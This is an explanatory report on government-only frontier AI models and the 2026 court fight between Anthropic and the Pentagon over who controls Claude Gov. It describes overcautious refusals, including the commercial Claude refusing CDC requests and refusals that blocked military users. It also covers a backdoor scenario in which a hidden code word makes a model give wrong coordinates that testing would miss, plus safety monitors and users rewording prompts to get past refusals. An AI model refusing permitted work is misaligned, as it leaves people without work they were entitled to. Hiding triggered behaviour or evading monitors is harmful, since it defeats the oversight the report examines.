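# Government-only versions of frontier AI models and the concentration of control in national security agencies

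## What a government-only model is and what controlling it means

A government-only version of a frontier AI model is a version of one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time that the developer has tuned for government users or offers only to them. Since 2024, American developers have supplied such versions to US military and intelligence agencies. They have also put ordinary commercial models on classified networks and given agencies early use of models the public cannot get. Unlike selling a security agency a truck or a spreadsheet program, giving it a model others cannot have raises the question of who ends up in control of the model.

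The question went to court in 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sued the US Department of Defense (which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025). The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* begins by describing the two positions. Anthropic wanted a promise that the government would not use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

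Control of a government-only model consists of at least four powers, which different people can hold, so it need not belong entirely to either the company or the department. Who holds each power determines whether there is merit to the claim that control is passing from firms to a few officials, or to the more serious fear that exclusive access could help a small group seize power.

### Three kinds of privileged access

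Privileged access means being able to use a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public and most other institutions cannot use. It covers three arrangements that are easy to confuse.

One is a version tuned to refuse less. Declining a user's request is sensible when the user could be anyone, but it hinders people whose job involves weapons, disease or espionage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when the commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, according to the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Until then, government customers could mostly choose only from ordinary models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, which Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* listed as available through Amazon's cloud. In June 2025, Anthropic announced models that "refuse less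 when engaging with classified information" in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), and limited them to people who work in classified environments.

In a second arrangement, an agency runs a commercial model on a classified system. When Microsoft won permission in January 2025 to run OpenAI's models in its top-secret cloud, Microsoft (2025) advertised them as offering the same capabilities that commercial customers had. The agency's advantage is that it can give the model secret documents without the developer seeing them. The model itself may be months old, as with GPT-4o, one of the models Microsoft won permission to run, which the public had been using since May 2024.

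Early or exclusive access to a stronger model may let an agency do things that others cannot yet do. The main American case is Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company had the model. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was deploying it around the same month. A model provided this way need not be tuned for government or run on a classified network.

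A government-only version is not necessarily cleared for classified data or better than a public one. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, dates from December 2025 and is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that in August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil, which OpenAI tailored to military users, and an approved version of xAI's Grok. The portal accepts sensitive data but not classified data, and it is not obviously better than what a civilian can buy. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that a paid Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect the model to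 an inbox, though this is only one person's impression.

### Weights, fine-tuning, classifiers and policies

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training. A comparatively short program turns the user's text into numbers, runs them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone who holds the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without asking its developer.

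Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, each of which shifts the weights slightly toward the desired answer. Training a model on thousands of questions about explosives, each followed by a polite refusal, will teach it to refuse similar questions, including ones in new wording. Training it on the same questions followed by full answers will make it refuse less. Because this behavior is in the weights, every copy of them has it, so the developer keeps some control over a copy that it may never have access to again. The federal appeals court in Washington relied on this point in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), when it upheld an exclusion of Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users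 asked.

A developer controls how its model behaves only until someone else retrains it. Scale AI, a defense contractor, spent about a year fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 into a military version called Defense Llama. Because Meta had published the model's weights, Scale AI could decide how this version would behave. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by November 2024 officials were trying it out on classified networks for work such as combat planning.

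A classifier is a smaller model that checks requests or answers and can flag or block them. It runs alongside the main model, so whoever runs the computers can switch it on or off, set its sensitivity and decide where its alerts go. A usage policy sets written limits on what customers may do with the supplier's model, but provides no technical means of enforcing them. The district court found that Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was a purely contractual limit, which the company could not enforce technically. An "all lawful purposes" clause (or "any lawful use", which means the same) removes even the contractual limit, so the government may use the model for anything the law allows.

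### How a model reaches a classified network

Both Claude and OpenAI's models reached classified networks through other companies. Claude did so under a 2024 deal with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, and Amazon Web Services. Fortune (2026) compared what such firms provide to the radios and runways that a new warplane needs. OpenAI's models came through Microsoft's Azure cloud. A model can also pass through two intermediaries, since Palantir was an early user of OpenAI's models inside Azure's secret and top-secret clouds, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025).

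The developer trains a model and gives a copy to the cloud provider or to the prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract with the agency and brings in others. The model is then tested. The district court found that in Claude's case, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run the tests, using prompts that mimic real work and comparing the answers with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Officials then authorize the service for a given level of secrecy, and users get access after that. On the Pentagon's scale, Impact Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data and Level 6 covers secret data, while a top-secret cloud needs approval under an intelligence-community directive, ICD 503. OpenAI's models had cleared all of these by April 2025. A newer model has to go through all these steps again, because the developer cannot patch a deployed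 model the way a phone maker patches a phone and must train and deliver a replacement.

Isolating a model from the internet limits what its developer can know and do. On a commercial service, customers' prompts go to servers that the developer runs or rents, where it can keep logs, run classifiers, replace the model or close an account. An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, so the developer can do none of this remotely. It learns how the model is used only from people with clearances who choose to tell it or are required to by contract. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no visibility and no "kill switch" after deployment, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government, which had argued the opposite, produced nothing to rebut it. The district court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot read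 the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model.

### Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 service of 2024

The earliest publicly known isolated deployment for US intelligence is Microsoft's. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported on 7 May 2024 that the company had placed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in an air-gapped cloud, on a network that only the US government could access. The model had gone live on 2 May, after 18 months of work that included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. It was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them, so secrets in one analyst's question could not later appear in someone else's answer.

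William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, said about 10,000 people could "theoretically" use the service. That figure is an upper limit on eligibility, and few people can have been using the service in May 2024, because the intelligence community had yet to test and accredit it. On the same day, DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) described it as a tool that Pentagon officials could use once it was accredited. Accreditation came on 16 January 2025, and DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* described the 2024 deployment as one for testing. The service was therefore installed on 2 May 2024, but authorized use across the agencies began more than eight months later. Newer models have since taken the same route, including GPT-5.2, the subject of Microsoft's *Announcing GPT 5.2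 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*.

Microsoft also called its service the first major language model to run fully cut off from the internet. A year earlier, in May 2023, Scale AI announced what it called the first language model on a classified network, for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, as Intelligence Community News reported in *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*. Both claims come from vendors, and both can be true, since Scale AI's customer was an Army corps and Microsoft's claim covers only "major" models in full isolation.

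### The four powers of control

Setting a model's behavior means deciding what it will do and what it will refuse, mainly through training but also through classifiers and the operator's standing instructions. Granting access means deciding which organizations and people may use the model, and which version they may use. Observing its use requires being able to see the prompts and answers, or logs of them, and understanding the work well enough to judge it. Stopping its use requires being able to cut off one user or all of them soon enough to make a difference.

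For each power, someone can have the legal right to use it without the practical ability, or the ability without the right. For example, a supplier may be entitled to end a contract over misuse but have no way of learning about it, while a system administrator may be able to shut the model down but lack the authority to do so.

In an invented case, an AI company called Larkfield tunes a model for a coast guard's intelligence branch so that it will answer detailed questions about smuggling. The contract forbids using it to profile law-abiding citizens. A cloud company runs the model in a sealed data center, and a prime contractor opens accounts for the people on a list that the branch's deputy director signs. The logs go to a two-person audit office. Only the director can order the cloud company to switch the model off.

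Suppose an analyst asks the model to write files on local journalists. Larkfield wrote the rule against this but will never learn of the request. If the model's training covered such a case, it refuses, at least until the analyst finds a wording that works. Otherwise it writes the files, and the auditors read about them some weeks later. The auditors can complain to the director, who may have wanted the files. The deputy director could remove the analyst from the list of approved users but does not see the logs. Each of these people could truthfully say that someone else controls the model. If the director then buys a second model from a supplier that never trained it to refuse such requests, Larkfield will have very little power over what the branch can do, even though its own model is unchanged.

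### Why market share is a poor guide

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model", meaning Anthropic's, as Vincent reported. If this was literally true, Anthropic had the whole market for the department's classified work, but it still could not read a prompt or switch anything off. There is also reason to doubt the claim, because OpenAI's models had held top-secret authorization since January 2025, and Fortune more cautiously described Claude as among the only models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Authorization does not prove use, however, so the department may have relied only on Anthropic's model in practice.

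Anthropic's share then collapsed because officials decided to cut it. Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report relayed in Korean by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Whether any of the other vendors can now see the prompts depends on their contracts and on how the networks are built, and sales figures are not evidence of either.

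A supplier's share affects its bargaining power. One that is hard to replace can hold out for its terms, and the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target for removing Claude because so many systems used it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that when a military uses several suppliers at once, each one is less able to enforce its usage policy. The limits that apply in practice then come from procurement terms and the rules for classified networks. That seems right about usage policies, but the analysis doesn't settle who reads the logs.

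### Main events, 2024 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 May 2024 | Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 service goes live, for testing | Manson; DefenseScoop |
| November 2024 | Officials experiment with Scale AI's Defense Llama on classified networks | DefenseScoop |
| 16 January 2025 | OpenAI's models gain top-secret authorization in Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes public in June | District Court; Anthropic |
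| July 2025 | Anthropic wins a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million | District Court |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini | Vincent |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts | District Court |
| 27 February 2026 | President Trump tells all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation and formalizes it on 3 March | District Court |
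| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces its plan to deploy Mythos for cyber defense | District Court |
| 28 April 2026 | Reuters, citing The Information, reports a classified agreement between Google and the Pentagon | Fudan University |
| 27 August 2026 | The district court in California rules the measures against Anthropic unlawful | District Court |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT Mil and Grok join GenAI.mil | Vincent |
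| 25 September 2026 | The appeals court in Washington upholds a separate exclusion of Anthropic, under a different statute | D.C. Circuit |
| 5 October 2026 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products | 정 |

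## Claude Gov: what Anthropic can see, change and stop

Claude Gov is one of the better-documented government-only models, because the lawsuits of 2026 forced Anthropic and the Pentagon to describe it on the record. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its order of 27 August 2026 that contractors had also sold products to the government that contained Claude or that they had built with it. Some officials may therefore have relied on Claude without knowing it.

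### What Anthropic tuned it to do

Anthropic based the models on feedback from government customers. They were supposed to refuse less when users gave them classified information, understand intelligence and defense documents better, handle the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. The company suggested using them for work ranging from strategic planning to threat assessment. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that they could run in top-secret environments.

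The claim about refusals is narrower than it may sound. A document with secrecy markings shown to a commercial model could plausibly have been leaked, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) confirms that standard versions of Claude may refuse to work with such material. Intelligence analysts read these documents routinely, so training the model to accept them removes an obstacle to their work without necessarily changing how it answers a request for help with a nerve agent. Anthropic told the appeals court that Claude Gov had "different safety guardrails" and gave the handling of classified material as its example.

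Anthropic also said Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. The announcement included no refusal rates, so readers cannot tell whether "refuse less" means refusing a few percent less often or almost never refusing.

Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists two separate products with similar names: Claude Gov, for classified environments on Amazon's cloud, and Claude for Government, an application approved for sensitive but unclassified work. According to the court, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced in August 2025 that they would deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Two months earlier, however, Anthropic had said that only people working in classified environments could use Claude Gov. Few judges or congressional aides work on classified networks, so the August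 agreement probably concerned mainly Claude for Government.

### Whether Claude's constitution applies

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. The company uses it in training, so it is the closest thing the public has to a specification of the model's character. Anthropic states that the constitution is "written for our mainline, general-access Claude models" and that it has models for specialized uses "that don't fully fit this constitution". It says it will keep evaluating how to make sure its models meet the document's core objectives.

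The passage does not name Claude Gov, but Claude Gov is clearly not a general-access model, because Anthropic built it for one kind of customer and only people in classified environments may use it. Most likely, the constitution applies to Claude Gov in part and Anthropic has not told the public which part. Readers therefore can't assume that a commitment in the constitution holds for the version that intelligence agencies use.

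### What remains of the commercial safeguards

The district court described three layers of protection on the commercial Claude, only some of which also exist on Claude Gov.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably | Anthropic trains this model too, but to refuse less with classified information |
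| Live safeguards | They detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records a risk score for each prompt; Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general policy | A looser policy with two lasting limits, which Anthropic can enforce only as a contract |

The live safeguards differ most. Suppose a user asks several times, in different words, how to make a pathogen spread more easily. On the commercial service, a safeguard may detect the pattern and block an answer. On Claude Gov, the monitor only records a high score for each prompt, and the model answers or refuses according to its training. Someone on the government's side may look at the scores later. The court did not identify who can read them, and the monitor has no effect if nobody does.

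Anthropic also loses what it would have learned from the scores. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes how the company regularly revises its usage policy and classifiers based on how people use its models. With Claude Gov, it has to rely on what customers choose to report. Anthropic told the district court that, apart from the negotiations over usage limits, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. That praise is weak evidence about misuse, because an official who was misusing the model would be unlikely to tell Anthropic.

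### The usage policy and its two limits

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed users to analyze foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do certain kinds of intelligence collection, none of which commercial customers could do. Anthropic never allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a human decision.

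Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits on technical as well as political grounds. In emails to the Pentagon, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that in surveillance work it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. The dispute went to court after the department insisted on "all lawful uses". In its complaint of March 2026, Anthropic asserted that the department had previously agreed to both limits. The court found that the department had not treated the limits as a security risk before the dispute, and had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force.

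The companies that agreed to this policy were the partners whose platforms carried Claude. If an analyst had used Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have had to find out, then either make a case against a partner such as Palantir or persuade the partner to act against its largest group of customers. The evidence would probably have been classified. A contract can still influence cautious officials and their lawyers, who generally don't want to breach one.

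Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case of the limits obstructing a military operation. Either the limits never hindered the military, or nobody told Anthropic when they did. His statement is compatible with the Washington appeals court's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Refusals come from training, so the model can refuse a task that the usage policy allows or perform one that it forbids.

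Two incidents from the court record suggest how Anthropic might have learned about a particular use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, declared that its leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Michael described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denied wanting such a role and offered contract language disclaiming it, and the court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond the usage policy. Even if Michael's account is right, the arrangement depended on the department making the call, and Claude would have worked just as well without one.

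The other incident began when an Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael cited the question as evidence of hostility. The court could not tell whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else, and Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Amodei later confirmed to the department that the company had no objection. Anthropic would be expected to ask a vendor if it had no logs of its own to consult.

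### The CDC refusals

In 2025, the commercial Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which shows how the commercial and government versions differ in practice. The court did not describe the prompts, but a reasonable guess is that they were about pathogens, since a public health laboratory and a would-be bioterrorist may need some of the same information. When a model serves only a disease-control agency, it is mostly safe to assume that the person asking has a good reason.

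When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government so that the CDC could use Claude in a way that suited its mission. It wrote to the Pentagon that the problem was almost resolved. Government lawyers still cited the problem repeatedly as a reason for distrust. The district court was unpersuaded because nothing in the record indicated that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the solution.

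The same refusals would have been harder to fix on a classified network. The platform's operators might have helped by rewording the model's standing instructions, but otherwise the agency would have had to wait for a new model. The isolation that the Pentagon wants prevents a supplier from interfering with a military operation, but it also prevents the supplier from quickly fixing an overcautious model during one.

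### How a new version gets in

The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version themselves, so after handing over a model, Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests. Once they approve the model, it completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon did not dispute that it controls when, and therefore whether, the replacement happens.

Anthropic can change almost anything about how a model behaves while training it, but after delivery it can change nothing until the department agrees to take another version. The old version may therefore stay in use for months after Anthropic has found a flaw in it.

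Some Anthropic engineers have security clearances, and the department can let them work on a deployed model. In the appeal, Michael submitted a declaration that listed ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery and mentioned cleared engineers. Anthropic answered that only the department could give these engineers access, and that they would be working on the department's behalf and under its oversight. An engineer with that access could still make a mistake or act in bad faith, as could any contractor with access to a sensitive system, but this is very different from Anthropic being able to switch Claude off remotely from its San Francisco headquarters.

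### From a kill switch to a poisoned model

The Pentagon's account of Anthropic's technical powers changed during the litigation. In his memorandum of 2 March 2026, the only analysis behind the supply chain risk designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a declaration on 17 March, he said it was reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration in the same case, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the time of summary judgment, when a court can rule without a trial if the key facts are not genuinely disputed, government lawyers were writing that real-time access "is not DoW's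 true concern".

A deployed Claude cannot drift in the way Michael described, because its weights stay the same however many people use it.

The court's finding that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model rests on unrebutted declarations by two of the company's executives, its chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business. The court did not have the servers inspected. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the networks, so they were in the best position to find any remote connection to Anthropic. The department had also announced an audit for malicious or unintended intrusions in Anthropic's technology, but it did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. Because the department's whole case depended on this point, the absence of such a claim is considerable evidence for the court's finding.

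The remaining fear was "model poisoning", that Anthropic might secretly train something harmful into the next version. The court pointed out that the department tests every version and had offered no evidence that the tests would miss this. That may be enough legally, but it is weak as engineering, because a test can only reveal behavior that its prompts bring out. If a developer trained a model to give slightly wrong coordinates whenever a particular code word appeared, testers could run 10,000 realistic prompts without that word and see nothing unusual.

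But every supplier of a frontier model could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The government had no evidence that Anthropic had ever tried to sabotage anything. Still, Anthropic does control Claude's training, and that control was a factor in an appeals court's decision to uphold a separate exclusion in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*).

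### Who holds the four powers over Claude Gov

Anthropic can set Claude Gov's behavior only before delivery. Its customers influence the training through their feedback, and the Pentagon can decline a version it dislikes. Once the model is inside a classified network, Anthropic influences its use only through what the model still refuses to do.

The government mostly controls access to the model. Anthropic chose to offer it only to national security customers, and could have declined to offer it at all. Within an agency, officials and the contractors who run the platforms decide who can use it. The government also decides which Anthropic employees may come near the deployed model, and it took 18 months to vet the company for its top-secret facility clearance.

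The power to observe Claude Gov's use belongs to the government and its contractors, whose systems hold the prompts and the risk scores.

Only the government and its contractors can stop a deployed model. Anthropic can withhold the next version and, in principle, end its contracts, but in February 2026 its right to end them looked doubtful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and President Trump threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the phase-out. Stopping was also slow for the government. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, but the department missed that target.

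## The dispute over "all lawful purposes" and the two court rulings

Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work had always banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department objected to these bans only when it wanted to use Claude more widely. In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department then told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two bans.

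Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, from December 2025 until early March 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who later ruled on the dispute, described these private negotiations as staid and respectful. On 15 January Amodei wrote that Anthropic had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

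By then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had extended the demand from one company to all of the department's AI suppliers. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into any contract through which the department buys AI services. The order appeared in a subsection on "responsible AI", under a title about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". On its face, the memorandum did not allow Michael to exempt Anthropic, though he continued to exchange drafts.

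The two sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". These statements mattered in court, where the judges had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its position on the contract or for talking about it publicly.

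### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to a later declaration by Heck, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the model was unsafe or open to tampering. He said the department had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

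Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

Lin found the two threats hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is essential to national security and the other that it is a danger. Hegseth could have believed that Claude was valuable and Anthropic unreliable, but forcing a company suspected of sabotage to keep supplying the product would make little sense as a way to prevent sabotage.

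Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### Two posts and a four-page memorandum

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He announced the order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline had passed.

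A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from paying for Claude in its accounting office. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order such a ban.

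Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, the first business day after the posts. The next day, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the department's chief information officer jointly recommended the designation, and Hegseth approved it. Anthropic received his letter on 4 March and had 30 days to appeal, but it learned the factual basis for the decision only after it sued. The file also contained a contractor's preliminary due diligence report from 26 February, and Lin found no evidence in that report of the risks the department alleged.

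Michael described a risk that had grown in four steps, none of which involved a discovery about the software. He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, when the company supposedly asked for a role in approving operations, when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and finally when its leaders questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation.

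Michael was also an unusual choice to assess the risk, because he was negotiating the contract at the same time. Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said in a declaration that reorganizations in 2025 had moved those involving AI to his office. On the morning of 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, he sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

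Civilian agencies began cutting Anthropic off within hours of Trump's post. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about doing business with it. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

### Elected officials and private limits

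The government argues that elected leaders and their appointees must direct the military. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can remove the chief executive of Anthropic. If each supplier could prohibit uses that the law allows, the limits on the armed forces would depend partly on which company had won a contract, and a change of management could alter them.

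Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on an AI vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses". The term "mass surveillance" is an example, because a search of foreign communications can also bring in messages from many Americans, and an intelligence officer would need to know in advance whether the contract permits it. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but he objects to a company selling its product and keeping a say over how the military uses it.

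One of Anthropic's two main replies was Amodei's technical argument that a supplier may decline uses its product cannot safely perform. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can state a maximum load without trying to command the air force. The argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance, because Amodei's essay also presented surveillance as a danger to democracy, which is a political judgment.

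The other reply was that the law has not kept up with the technology. Suppose an agency lawfully holds the location records of a million people. Its human analysts can examine perhaps a few hundred of them closely, but a capable model could write a file on everyone. Writing those files may be just as lawful, because nobody drafting the rules expected it to be practical. A promise to stay within the law would then protect people much less than it appears to.

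The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have changed little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who gets to decide how Claude is used. Anthropic wanted the limits in the contract because the Pentagon's intentions could change without anyone outside the department knowing.

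The government is right that Congress, not Amodei, should fix gaps in surveillance law. But that does not oblige a company to sell its product for uses that fall into those gaps before Congress acts, and Thayer does not claim that it does. Hegseth also weakened the government's appeal to democratic accountability by failing to inform Congress properly about the designation. Congress required the defense secretary to tell its committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth sent them six identical notices without that explanation.

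### How much of a veto Anthropic had

In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Anthropic had no technical means of stopping an operation, but its contracts ruled out two kinds of use in advance. A commander who wanted to use Claude for a lawful autonomous strike would have faced a prohibition that no elected official had approved. If that counts as a veto, it applied to those two uses, and the department had accepted it for about two years.

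Michael's claim about an "approval role" would have been more serious. He made it in the memorandum of 2 March without giving a date or details. He first tied it to the December meeting and the alleged requirement to call Anthropic in real time for an exception on 24 March, in a declaration for the lawsuit.

Such a call would have loosened the contract, since its purpose was to permit something the limits prohibited. But the arrangement could have been unworkable, and Michael had good reason to reject it. If hundreds of drones were approaching a base, too many for people to approve each shot, an officer who wanted Claude to direct the defense would first have to reach an Anthropic executive by phone. However, Lin found no evidence of a wider demand in the three months of emails and contract drafts that followed the meeting, so the calls were at most an idea raised during negotiation.

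The two courts also gave different accounts of the Anthropic executive's question about an actual operation. Lin saw only a question of unclear purpose. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described a dispute over whether the contract prohibited using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, which left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. Such doubt would support Thayer's practical argument. However, Michael himself had written in his memorandum that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use, so it is hard to see how the contract left the department in much doubt.

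### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and on 27 August ruled them unlawful on three main grounds.

The first was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found evidence of a retaliatory motive in the posts, where Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in Michael's complaints about the press. The timing also suggested retaliation, since Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal.

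The government answered that it was reacting to the refusal itself and would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin pointed out that the department had worked under the limits for two years without showing any distrust of the company. The government's lawyers also maintained that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that, if so, accepting the clause on 27 February would not have removed the risk, and the refusal could not fully explain the punishment. Her argument is good but not conclusive, because officials might reasonably expect less sabotage from a supplier that had willingly accepted their terms.

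At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The second ground was due process. The government had publicly labeled Anthropic a security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it notice or a chance to reply. Lin thought a reply would have made a difference, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's mistaken belief that the company had access to deployed models.

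The third ground concerned section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces, the statute the department had cited. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as meaning covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that Hegseth had not genuinely considered milder measures, such as removing Claude under ordinary procurement rules, and that the wrong official had assessed the risk.

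Anthropic lost on some claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. More importantly for other suppliers, she did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits on its use. The department remained free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another vendor.

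### The appeals court's ruling and the dissent

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under that act, so Anthropic had to bring a separate case there. The two laws look similar, but several differences in their wording and scope affected the outcome.

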